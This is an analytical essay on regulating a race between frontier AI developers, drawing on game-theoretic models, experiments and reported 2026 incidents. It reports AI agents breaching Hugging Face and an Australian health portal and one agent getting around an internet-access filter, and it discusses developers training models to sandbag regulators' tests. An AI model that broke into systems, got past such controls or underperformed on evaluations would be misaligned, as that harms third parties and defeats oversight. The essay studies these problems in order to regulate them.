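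In the equations, this cycle centers on the point where a third of companies are unsafe and a third of regulators enforce. If the fine doubles to 3, the share of regulators enforcing falls to a sixth and a third of companies are still unsafe, as Tsebelis would predict. Doubling the regulators' net reward to 3 instead reduces the unsafe share to a sixth. In this model, a government that wanted fewer violations would do better to spend money on its regulators than to raise fines. However, rewards do not guarantee that users will trust AI. In several simulations adoption never takes hold, and regulators and companies then have no reason to make an effort.

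The other remedy is for users to adopt AI only when the regulator has a good reputation, which is public in the model. A regulator that stops enforcing then loses its funding. In the simulations, funding is worth 4 and enforcement costs 0.5, so the regulator gains by enforcing even when every company complies. This breaks the cycle, so users trust, companies comply and regulators enforce.

If enforcement costs 5 instead, the funding no longer covers it, so regulators enforce only if there are enough violators to catch and the rewards for catching them are high. Conditional trust can then leave users worse off, because they refuse unsafe AI when regulators aren't enforcing, even if it would still have benefited them a little.

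This remedy seems unlikely to work in a race between frontier developers. Users in the model have power because a company earns nothing until they adopt its product. But in Gan's model, training a stronger system is dangerous even before any customer can refuse it, and a catastrophe would also harm people who never used the product. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that their model does not fully capture the race between companies. The model's more useful lesson for a race is that the regulator's funding should depend on whether it enforces the rules.

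### Journalists and language models in the same game

Users can reward good regulators only if they know which ones are good. Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025), in *Media and responsible AI governance*, extend the model with commentators, such as journalists, who tell users whether to adopt a system. A commentator can pay to investigate and always be right, or save the money and guess. Commentators gain or lose reputation depending on whether their recommendations are correct.

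In one version, commentators investigate developers. If they do this honestly, users refuse unsafe products. An unsafe developer then sells nothing, while a safe one earns 4 and spends 0.5 on safety, so developers build safely even though regulators do not enforce. Balabanova and colleagues call this "soft" regulation. In the other version, commentators investigate regulators. Fines are still necessary, but regulators have more reason to impose them because users stay away when enforcement is poor.

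Both versions depend on the cost of investigating. In the simulations, a commentator who guesses is wrong half the time. When users follow the recommendations, investigating is worthwhile if it costs less than half the sum of the reputation gained by being right and the reputation lost by being wrong. If an investigation costs 0.5, that sum has to exceed 1. If it costs 5, the sum has to exceed 10, and below that factual reporting can collapse and unsafe development can increase. Balabanova and colleagues therefore recommend making developers, regulators and AI systems more transparent. Investigating frontier development is likely to be costly because much of the relevant conduct takes place inside the company.

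In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had large language models play the three roles in Alalawi and colleagues' game. GPT-4o played all three roles in some games, and Mistral Large did in others. The researchers described the payoffs in a prompt, and the players chose without communicating, either once or over ten rounds.

In the single-round games, conditional trust had opposite effects with the two models. With GPT-4o, users trusted more, and developers and regulators complied more. With Mistral Large, users mostly refused AI, developers were unsafe and regulators did not enforce. When enforcement reduces the regulator's payoff only slightly, both outcomes are equilibria, because no player gains by being the only one to change. The payoffs alone therefore do not determine which outcome to expect, and the players may simply have started with different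 expectations of one another under the two models.

Over ten rounds of the game, developers and regulators played by GPT-4o began by cooperating and then cooperated less. With Mistral Large, cooperation fell at first and then recovered. Buscemi and colleagues hypothesize that the models' choices reflect both the payoffs they are given and patterns in their training data. Because the result reverses when the model changes, it is poor evidence of how human regulators would behave. The experiments are more informative about the risk of letting such models make regulatory decisions, which the researchers warn against. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones might play differently.

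### Paying for deterrence

Rewarding regulators for catching violators has a weakness when companies can see how closely a regulator is monitoring them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this problem in a proposed system, the regulatory market. The government sets safety targets and requires each AI company to hire a licensed private regulator, and the regulators compete for clients.

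Unlike Alalawi and colleagues, Bova and his co-authors include a race. Companies compete for a large prize, and those that neglect safety move faster but risk disaster. Before the race, each regulator decides whether to invest in good detection tools. In the main example, investing raises a regulator's chance of detecting an unsafe company from zero to 60 percent. Investing also lowers the regulator's profit by 1. Companies see the regulator's choice before they make their own, so they can choose to be safe if it has invested and unsafe otherwise.

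The government can pay regulators through a bounty or through what Bova and colleagues call a vigilant incentive, and in the example either payment is worth 1.2. A regulator gets the bounty only when it catches an unsafe company. Every regulator gets the vigilant incentive, but the government takes it back if the regulator missed unsafe conduct that it should have detected.

Suppose companies are safe only when their regulator invests. Under a bounty, a regulator that invests loses 1 because it has no unsafe companies to catch, while one that does not invest breaks even. Regulators therefore stop investing, and companies become unsafe. Under the vigilant incentive, a regulator that invests keeps its payment and ends up with 0.2, while one that does not invest loses the payment because its clients are unsafe, and ends up with 0. Regulators are then better off investing, and companies are safe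 because they know this.

The bounty fails because a successful threat never has to be carried out. Once a regulator has deterred misconduct, it has no violations to catch, and a funder who pays by results will stop paying it. A government that judged an AI agency by how many enforcement actions it takes could make the same mistake.

The vigilant incentive also fails if companies are unsafe whatever the regulator does. An investing regulator then keeps the payment only 36 percent of the time, so it expects to receive about 0.43, which is less than the cost of 1, and regulators stop investing. A payment above about 2.8 would keep them investing, but they would then also invest when the risk of disaster was low, slowing companies down for little benefit. Bova and colleagues call this overregulation. They find that when the risks are uncertain, a regulatory market balances overregulation against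 safety better than direct government regulation does.

The scheme also needs someone to discover what a regulator missed, or the government will never take back a payment, so Bova and colleagues accept that the government must monitor AI companies itself. A private regulator can increase what a government achieves, but in this model it cannot replace the government's own monitoring.

### Restraint that forestalls regulation

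A company that expects regulation can wait for it or act first in the hope of avoiding it. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) treats acting first as a form of entry deterrence. Firms try to keep consumers out of politics, much as an established firm in standard economic models tries to keep a competitor out of its market. Consumers would have to spend time and money to win a law, and firms can make that effort less worthwhile by voluntarily doing part of what the law would require.

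Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 6 to consumers and that campaigning for it would cost them 4. They would campaign and end up 2 better off. If firms voluntarily adopt restraints worth slightly more than 2 to consumers, the law would add less than 4, so campaigning would no longer be worthwhile. Consumers end up slightly better off than they would have been after a campaign, and firms avoid the stricter law. Maxwell and colleagues establish conditions under which self-regulation is a Pareto improvement, benefiting some people and harming nobody, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

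Firms' restraint depends on the threat of regulation. If the law cost consumers 7 to obtain, they would never campaign for it, and firms would have no law to forestall. Maxwell and colleagues tested this part of the theory on toxic chemical releases, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat, and found that firms cut their releases as membership grew.

Later experiments support the idea that self-regulation reduces the demand for laws. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, reports how voters, activists and government officials responded to companies' voluntary environmental programs. Fairly modest programs made all three groups less inclined to seek strict government regulation, especially when every company in the industry had joined. This makes Maxwell and colleagues' favorable result less reassuring,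 because it holds only if people correctly judge how much a voluntary program is worth to them. If a modest program satisfies them, they may give up a law that would have benefited them more.

The effect of industry-wide membership fits the fourth policy in the two-developer game, where both developers bear the cost if either one races. A cautious developer still bears that cost if its rival races. A company hoping to prevent a law for the whole AI industry would therefore need its competitors to slow down too.

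A voluntary program can also be a sign that the threat of regulation is weak. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, considers agreements in which a government offers firms publicity and modest technical help for meeting environmental goals. Earlier work had treated such agreements as a cheap way to avoid inefficient regulation, but Lyon argues that governments may use these weak agreements because political opposition rules out a tax. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence may have a similar origin, if the administration had no stricter measure it was willing to adopt.

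Companies also restrain themselves for reasons unrelated to new laws. Innes and Sam (2008) list several such reasons for firms to reduce pollution voluntarily, including avoiding future liability, preventing boycotts and attracting fewer inspections. A firm may even want stricter standards if they would raise its rivals' costs. Restraint while a law is under discussion therefore does not prove that a company is trying to prevent the law.

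### The pauses of August and September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work in the summer of 2026, after their models broke into other organizations' systems. According to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, had probably attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, earlier that month. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) that Anthropic had disclosed breaches by its models during misconfigured evaluations.

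OpenAI's first pause concerned Astra, a model it had not yet released. Reuters (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* that OpenAI could not rule out that the model had reached its "critical" capability level. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in the part of reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release (Axios, August 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for success. OpenAI's largest planned run of this kind stayed on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026).

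Anthropic described its own measures at the end of August in a post called *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). It had halted external cybersecurity evaluations, and for several weeks it had paused the reinforcement learning environments it considered riskier.

In September OpenAI paused again, on a larger scale. Press Trust of India (September 2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, traced the decision to 20 September, when an agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would also pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press (September 2026), in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer and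 reported that OpenAI would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards in place. Reuters (September 2026), in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, reported that OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

The companies' stated reasons concern control over their own systems. The pauses in training meet the definition of pacing while they last, because the companies chose to hold back development. Shelving a release is less clearly pacing, because a company can keep a model from customers and still build on it.

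Some of the conditions for pre-emptive self-regulation were present. The companies acted in public, and the incidents had given politicians a reason to consider new rules. But the timing does not show whether the threat of regulation influenced the companies, because the same incidents increased both that threat and the danger of continuing. Maxwell and colleagues could at least compare firms' conduct with a separate measure of political pressure, which is not possible with two companies over two months.

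Other features fit the theory less well. A two-week pause gives the public little lasting benefit, so it should do little to reduce demand for a law. OpenAI and Anthropic also paused different activities at different times, whereas the experiments found the largest effect when a whole industry took part. In September OpenAI asked for regulation, as Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. This could still be pre-emption, since a company might support one law to avoid a harsher one, but a firm trying to keep the government out altogether would not ask for regulation.

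The two-developer game suggests how a company could pause without any threat from the government. In the original table, a developer that is careful alone gets 1 while its rival gets 8, so no developer would choose to be careful alone. The table leaves out the harm to a company if its agents break into another business. The company might have to pay damages, or lose customers or control of its systems. If racing exposed it to an expected loss of more than 3 from such a break-in, it would be careful whatever its rival did, as if it faced a penalty of that size. The expected loss would shrink as the company's safeguards improved, and the company would then have reason to speed up again.

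A company that paused to forestall regulation should keep going slowly for as long as the threat of regulation lasts, while one that paused to regain control should resume when its safeguards are ready. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August, and political pressure was still growing in early September, according to Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (September 2026). This is slight evidence that OpenAI paused to regain control. Better evidence would require an independent account of what each company stopped and when it started again.

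## What a regulator can see of a race, and how developers hide or outrun it

Nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic could tell how much their pauses slowed them down, and a regulator has the same difficulty with racing. Whether a developer is racing also depends on what it would do under a rule that bound its rivals too, which a regulator cannot observe when no such rule exists. The regulator can observe how fast and how carefully a developer works, but then has to judge whether competition is the reason.

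### Signs of racing

The interval between releases is the easiest sign to observe, because companies announce their models. If a company goes from releasing a major model every six months to every three, and each release comes soon after a rival's, competition is a likely reason. But a company can split one advance into several small releases, or keep its strongest model for internal use. A regulator who watches only releases would not know that an internal model exists. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026, but according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, the model mainly responsible for that month's attack on Hugging Face was a different one, which OpenAI did not intend to release.

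The time a company spends on safety testing before a release is closer to what a regulator wants to know, because racing partly means cutting precautions. A sudden fall from eight weeks to two would be worrying. However, automation can shorten testing without making it worse, and a company can spend a long time on tests that no model would fail. The regulator would therefore also need to know which tests the company ran and whether a bad result could have delayed the release. Testing also carries risks. The attack on Hugging Face took place during an internal cybersecurity evaluation.

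The split of compute between capability research, safety research and customers corresponds most directly to speed in the models, because it is what the labs in Gan's model choose. But a regulator who looked only at percentages could be misled. A lab that spends half of its 100 units of compute on capability research uses 50 units. If its compute doubles in six months, as in Gan's model, and it cuts the share for capability research to a quarter, it still uses 50 units.

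Dividing research into safety and capabilities is also difficult. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* predicts that most research will be a mixture of the two, and that companies will understand the mixture better than any regulator. It proposes making companies publish the results, and most of the code, of any work done with the compute they count as safety research. A company that used this compute to improve its models would then fund the work alone but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code and algorithms out of safety experiments to avoid publishing them, which would make the experiments less relevant to the companies' real systems.

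Incidents are the hardest sign to dismiss, but they come late, and how many are found depends on how hard a company looks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that OpenAI was retrospectively reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs" when it discovered that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal. A company that had not done such a review would have had fewer incidents on record. Punishing companies by the number of incidents they report would therefore discourage them from searching.

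A regulator can track how far a developer has gone by measuring its models' capabilities. AI Futures Project suggests using something like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into a single number, perhaps with more weight on dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. Anyone can test a public model, but a regulator needs the company's cooperation to test an internal one, which may be months ahead. The regulator also can't tell from a high score whether the company was careful throughout or dropped its precautions because a rival was catching up.

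### An experiment on unsafe choices

The rival's part in this matters, according to an online experiment in which participants played companies developing a technology. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) matched participants in pairs and analysed the choices of 338 people. In each round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps. Unsafe also earned 1.4 more points in the round, whatever the other player did. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each further round. The player who had gone farthest won 100 points, or the players shared them if they tied.

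A player who won or tied could still lose everything earned in the task if they had chosen Unsafe in any round. The researchers set a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, and the player's risk was that maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 percent maximum had a 30 percent chance of losing everything.

The researchers preregistered two main hypotheses: that people would choose Unsafe less often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would predict their behavior. The data supported neither hypothesis, and Unsafe choices were almost equally common at 60 and 90 percent. The researchers added the 10 percent version later.

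The findings about rivals come from exploratory analyses done after these null results. The opponent's last move was the most reliable predictor of a participant's choice. For a participant who had just chosen Safe and was level in the race, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe. Participants who started with Unsafe also tended to choose it more often later.

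The evidence that falling behind makes people less careful is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of choosing Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out the first-round choice (p = 0.113). For participants who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again were instead slightly higher with a lead. Fernández Domingos and Han also warn against reading any of these associations as causal, because each choice depends on the whole history of the race.

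The setting also differs from frontier AI in important ways. The players risked only their own earnings, whereas an AI catastrophe would hit everyone, and they had only two moves, fewer than a real developer has. Still, if developers copy each other's lapses as the players did, a regulator should compare developers instead of reviewing each on its own. It would also gain more by responding to the first lapse than to a later one, since the first may cause others.

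### When capabilities stay hidden

Participants in the experiment could see each other's moves after every round, but AI companies often learn what a rival has built only when it releases a model. Fudenberg and Koh study the consequences in an extension of their game of racing and pacing. Both firms start by keeping pace with the safety threshold, which moves at speed g. Whatever a firm develops stays hidden for a fixed lag, L, until the firm deploys it. Only deployed models earn profits or create danger.

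Suppose one firm secretly switches to full speed, which is 1. It gains 1 − g units of capability on its rival per unit of time. After a lag of L, when the rival can react, the cheating firm leads by L(1 − g). The rival then races too, but both firms now move at the same speed, so the lead remains. The threat of a race therefore deters cheating less as the lag grows. The cheating firm still faces the danger that the race creates, but from a more profitable position.

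Their formula shows how much the lag matters in an example like the earlier one, with α = 2, β = 1, g = 1/2, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard of 0.9 above the threshold. Permanent pacing earns each firm 0.40 per unit of current profit. Breaking away earns 0.345 if the rival notices at once, 0.382 if the lag is 0.3 units of time, and 0.410 if it is 1 unit. Breaking away becomes more profitable than pacing once the lag exceeds about 0.61.

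The length of the lag affects whether pacing is an equilibrium only at intermediate hazards. When the hazard is low, pacing fails however quickly firms reveal their models. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium at any lag, because a firm is better off avoiding the danger even if its rival would never find out that it had raced. Once there is a lag, it is also an equilibrium at any hazard for both firms to race from a level start, since neither can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

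Fudenberg and Koh suggest that firms could shorten the lag by admitting an embedded evaluator, an outside organization that follows research inside the company, such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. The case for this is stronger than their model implies. In the model, a system is harmless until its developer deploys it, but an internal AI system was the main cause of the attack on Hugging Face. If unreleased systems are already dangerous, cheating exposes the firm to some risk earlier, which should deter it a little, but it also exposes everyone else before they know that anything has changed.

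However, faster monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) analyse a race in which a firm that stops can never restart. The danger comes from developing the technology further, so it ends when both firms have stopped. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point where the extra danger outweighs the extra profit for a firm whose rival has already stopped.

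In the next version of the model, news of a stop arrives after a random delay. If the average delay is too long, it is an equilibrium for both firms to race until disaster strikes, because a firm that stopped would lose ground for a long time before its rival followed. If the average delay is short enough, both firms stop in every equilibrium, and their overshoot shrinks roughly in proportion to the delay. In one example, where disaster arrives at a rate of 1 per unit of time, endless racing becomes an equilibrium only if the average delay exceeds 15 units, so even slow monitoring would rule it out.

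The requirement is much stricter if each firm suspects that the other will never stop. Suppose, in the same example, that each thinks there is only about an 8 percent chance that its rival is willing to stop. If news takes more than about 2.3 units of time on average, the firms can still coordinate on stopping together, although racing to disaster is also an equilibrium. If it takes between 0.56 and 2.3 units, every equilibrium ends in disaster, because news arrives quickly enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 0.56 units, a willing rival would follow so soon that a firm gains by stopping first.

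A modest improvement in transparency could therefore do harm when two firms distrust each other. A government could avoid this by ordering both to stop on the same day, so that neither had to go first, but it would need a way to check that they had.

### How long governments wait to find out

The response lag has four stages: something happens, someone detects it, the government hears of it, and the government decides what to do. Two incidents in 2026 show how long the first three can take. In one, an OpenAI agent gained access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The other is the attack on Hugging Face, for which the dates come from OpenAI's technical report and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

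| Stage | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | 19 June, Australian time | 11–13 July |
| Detection | By 12 August, by OpenAI | By 16 July, by Hugging Face; on 20 July OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible |
| Disclosure to a government body | 10 September, by OpenAI to Services Australia | 20 July at the earliest, by OpenAI to the EU's AI Office |
| Disclosure to the public | 24 September, by the Australian government | 16 July, by Hugging Face |

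In the Medicare case, detection took up to 54 days, and OpenAI then waited at least another 29 before it told the agency that runs the portal. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts the 84 days from 18 June, the US date when the agent first got in. Australia's own systems had not detected the breach. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an investigation would examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

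The government added to the delay once it had the information. OpenAI emailed an address where the public reports security problems, which staff checked once a day. Staff first looked at the message almost 36 hours after it arrived, according to Information Age's account of documents that a minister released to parliament on 23 November. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard of the breach nine days after the email. A regulator could shorten this stage cheaply by giving developers a contact who is always on duty.

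News of the Hugging Face attack came out much faster because the victim noticed it. But the public knew about the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. A regulator who read Hugging Face's announcement could have started looking for an attacker without suspecting that an AI developer's evaluation was the cause.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misaligned behavior by its models, along with six reports. None of the reports seems to have mentioned the Medicare breach, which OpenAI had known about since August. Tom's Hardware explains that the framework puts incidents affecting other organizations on a "Slow Track" for security reasons. There is a good argument for delaying the public announcement, since revealing a weakness before its owner has repaired it could help other attackers, but this does not justify waiting to warn the owner or the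 government in private.

A lag this long could be decisive in a fast race. In Gan's model, racing labs get through the more dangerous half of the capability scale in about three months, so a government that learned of a warning sign after 83 days would have about a week of that period left. It would still have to decide what to do, and the review that Australia ordered in September did not restrict any developer. The true lag may be even longer, because a company could have been cutting precautions for months before the first incident.

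### What developers have to report

Laws can speed up disclosure by making it compulsory. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". LawAI argues that this duty is narrower than it appears, mainly because legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident before they added rules for these models.

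The definition of a serious incident was meant for AI systems, which the Act distinguishes from the models they use as components. An incident counts as serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of certain fundamental-rights obligations, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and property here appears to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, OpenAI may therefore have had no duty to report the attack.

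The Commission has tried to fill the gap with guidelines that treat serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice that OpenAI has signed does the same. LawAI finds this reading persuasive, since the duty is meant to inform regulators about dangerous models. But neither document binds companies or courts. It is also unclear whether companies must report near misses, in which a model does something dangerous but causes no serious harm.

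Internal models are another gap, because the Act applies mainly to models that a company has placed on the EU market. It might not have covered the internal model behind the Hugging Face attack. The AI Office probably had a firmer claim to a report because GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and once the Act covered the incident, the duty to report extended to information about the internal model. If OpenAI had used only the internal model, that duty would have been more doubtful. A developer could therefore be required to tell the regulator less about its most advanced work than about a product it already sells.

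OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, but not an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a registry of software packages. It has not said whether it reported the Medicare breach. LawAI suggests that uncertainty about the law may be part of the reason. Three incidents at one company cannot show how often developers fail to report incidents, but they show that the AI Office could not count on hearing of every serious case.

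California's reporting law, SB 53, sets a higher bar in some respects. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) or a loss of control over the model only if someone dies or is injured. Another category of incident has to be reported only if it involves 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The last category covers models that deceive their developers, but only if this "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", which a developer could dispute in almost any case. Large developers also send California summaries of their own assessments of risks from internal use, so a company can limit what officials learn by assessing those risks less thoroughly.

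LawAI recommends that California list events that anyone could recognize, such as a model getting around its developer's controls, and require developers to report them whether or not harm follows. The duty would apply to the developer, not to particular models, so it would cover internal systems and those still in training. Developers would also have to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, which would make it harder for them to benefit from not looking for incidents. For the EU, LawAI suggests rewarding companies that report, possibly by protecting them from penalties, as in aviation.

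### Ways around a rule

Companies that expect a rule can change their behavior before it takes effect. Suppose Fudenberg and Koh's two firms are level with the safety threshold, which rises by half a unit a year, and a government announces that it will cap their speed at half a unit a year, starting in one year. If they race until then, they will be half a unit above the threshold when the cap begins. They will then rise at the same rate as the threshold, so the danger will last as long as the cap does. Ending the danger would take a complete pause of one year.

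The announcement could also give each firm a new reason to race. A cap on speed preserves whatever lead a firm has when the cap begins, which makes being ahead on that date more valuable. A limit on the level of capability would remove much of this advantage, because a firm that had already passed the limit would have to wait. The government could also act without notice. AI Futures Project believes that the United States could order a temporary pause almost immediately, and proposes one as a stopgap while officials prepare better rules. It does not present the pause as a remedy for rushing, but a pause that took effect at once would leave firms no time to rush.

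A company can prepare for the end of a restriction by stockpiling. AI Futures Project considers a rule that would require companies to use all their compute to serve customers, which would stop them from training frontier models. A company could generate large amounts of training data before the rule begins and use it once the rule ends. It could also have an outside firm produce the data, or save what its models write for customers and train on that. Progress might then resume with a jump that measurements taken during the restriction would not have revealed.

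For the last two methods, the proposed remedy is for companies to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on records from customers. Auditors with the same access to internal systems as employees would check that the compute really serves customers. According to the project, interviewing and protecting whistleblowers might be enough if penalties were severe. That seems plausible for a large diversion of compute, which many employees would notice. None of these measures deals with data that a company generated before the rule began, though an auditor could record what data the company held on the first day and watch for its later use.

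A rule that tightens as capability rises gives companies a reason to score badly on capability tests. A developer could train its models to underperform on the regulator's tests, particularly tests of the ability to do AI research, and keep their full ability for its own work. Private tests would make this harder, because the company could not prepare for questions it had never seen. AI Futures Project also suggests briefly training the model on AI research tasks to bring out hidden abilities, and having AI auditors search the company's research for signs that the company trained the model to underperform. It considers such cheating likely to be detectable, but regulators have not yet used these methods for this purpose.

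The simplest way to escape a rule about products is to make progress without releasing any. A company could delay its next release, appear to slow down, and use the unreleased model to speed up its own research. Outside tests of public models would not detect this, and the company's models would get further and further ahead of what the regulator knew about. Auditors would therefore also have to see evaluations of internal models. AI Futures Project also proposes making companies wait, perhaps nine months, after a model finishes training before they use it for AI research. Models would then probably reach the public before they helped to build their successors, which would reverse the usual order and give outsiders time to examine them. Auditors would still have to decide which uses of a model counted as AI research.

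Some development might escape auditors. In *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, an informal online conversation, a contributor to the AI group Anima Labs argues that a serious threat of regulation would scatter untracked computing power across gray and black markets, and that restrictions on training could not hold for more than three or four years. The contributor offers no measurements, so the claim is best read as a warning about incentives. AI Futures Project, however, expects embedded auditors and government enforcement to be sufficient within a single country. It says software checks could make enforcement more robust, because a company would probably have to tamper physically with its own data centers to defeat them. States have more ways to hide development, so for an agreement between them it recommends developing hardware-based checks before they are needed.

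## Rules announced in advance that adjust to developers' conduct

A government that learns about a race gradually can decide in advance how it will respond to what it learns. The simplest such rule is a conditional pause: a developer must stop improving its models once they do too well on tests of dangerous abilities, and may continue only after showing that it has dealt with the danger.

### Pauses triggered by test results

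Under one 2023 proposal, models would be tested for the ability to copy themselves to other computers and keep running without human help. A developer would have to pause once its model could do 80 percent of the necessary steps with 80 percent reliability. At the time, people worried about AI risk disagreed over whether to ask for a rule like this or an unconditional pause, such as an immediate ban on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

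Supporters of the conditional version argued that a later pause would be more useful, because researchers could spend it studying more capable models. It might also last longer, since clear signs of danger would make people more willing to stop. And a government could adopt the rule more easily, because no company would have to give up anything it was already doing.

Supporters of an immediate pause replied that governments take years to negotiate treaties, so waiting for a warning sign would mean starting too late. An unconditional pause is also simpler to write and harder to game. Supporters of a conditional pause accepted that a test might miss a dangerous model, but thought setting the trigger low enough would make this unlikely.

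Toner and Fist, summarizing workshops on regulating frontier AI held in the summer of 2023, thought it was too early to write tests into law because experts had not agreed on which tests to use. They suggested having developers report the tests they already ran and turning these into requirements over time. They also wanted regulators to have the power to update the definition of a frontier model regularly. That would keep a rule from going out of date, but developers would find the rule harder to predict because officials could change what triggers it.

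Later experience gives some support to the conditional version. In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote that a well-known 2023 open letter calling for a pause seemed premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. They wrote this the month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The argument that a later pause is more useful depends on how safety research works. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) calculates the best time to start a pause. It uses the same 18-month takeoff as Gan's model of racing labs, but replaces the race with a lab that follows the regulator's rule. The lab stops capability research for 12 months, uses the freed compute for safety research during that time, and then resumes its earlier path.

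If safety research is equally productive throughout the takeoff, the best time to pause is at the start, which cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. An immediate pause is still best if safety research becomes three times as productive by the end. Waiting makes a noticeable difference only if both productivity rises this much and half of what researchers learn from early models stops being useful for later ones. The best time to pause is then just after month 9, which leaves a 27 percent probability of catastrophe, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause.

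A trigger that goes off too late can do harm. In a related calculation, where the lab continues along its original path after a short pause, pausing after about month 16.7 raises the risk. The lab would spend the pause running a model that is already dangerous, and little development would remain that the new knowledge could make safer. If the lab sends all its compute to customers during the pause, the cutoff moves up to month 14.8. Because half of the capability gains come in the last three months, a test that detects danger a few weeks late could miss the period when a pause would still help.

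### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo's adaptive speed limit sets a separate cap for each date, which allows finer adjustment than a pause that is either on or off. The cap applies to the technology's scale, which can mean how far a firm has developed the technology or how widely it has deployed it.

In their model, a technology is either good or dangerous, and nobody knows which at first. Society gains from a larger scale if the technology is good and loses if it is dangerous. A firm chooses the scale in each period and can never reduce it. The firm learns by doing, because operating at a larger scale reveals new effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to appear. Scaling up may lock in harm, while waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects might appear only after wide use over a long time, so discovering them would require both kinds of learning.

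The firm wants to take more risk than society wants it to, either because others bear much of the harm or because the firm keeps an outsized share of the gains. It also knows at least as much as the regulator, who cannot tell how much more the firm knows or how far the firm's interests differ from society's.

At each date, the regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. Good news can raise the cap and bad news can leave it unchanged, but the cap never falls because scaling up is irreversible in the model.

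An example with invented numbers shows why this works. Suppose moving to the next scale would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is good and a loss of 10 if it is dangerous. The firm would also gain 10 if the technology is good, but would lose only 2 if it is dangerous. Moving to the next scale then benefits society on average if the chance that the technology is good is above one half, but it benefits the firm on average if that chance is above one sixth.

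While the regulator puts the chance at 40 percent, it keeps the cap in place. If new evidence raises its estimate to 60 percent, it lifts the cap because it expects society to gain 2. The firm may know more than the regulator. If the firm privately puts the chance at 10 percent, it expects to lose 0.8 by scaling up, so it holds back, and society avoids an expected loss of 8. If the firm's private estimate is 30 percent, it scales up even though the expected loss to society is 4.

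The regulator has already allowed for the apparent failure in that second case, because its estimate of 60 percent is an average over everything the firm might privately know. If the firm always scaled up to the cap, society would gain 2 on average. The firm can depart from this only by holding back, which it does only when its news is so bad that society would want it to. Society's expected gain is therefore at least 2, whatever the firm knows.

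No other policy could guarantee more, because the firm might know only what the regulator knows. In that case, the regulator could do no better than choose the scale itself, which gives society 2. Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem shows that, across their whole model, the adaptive speed limit has the best worst-case outcome over all the ways the firm might learn and all the risk-loving preferences it might have.

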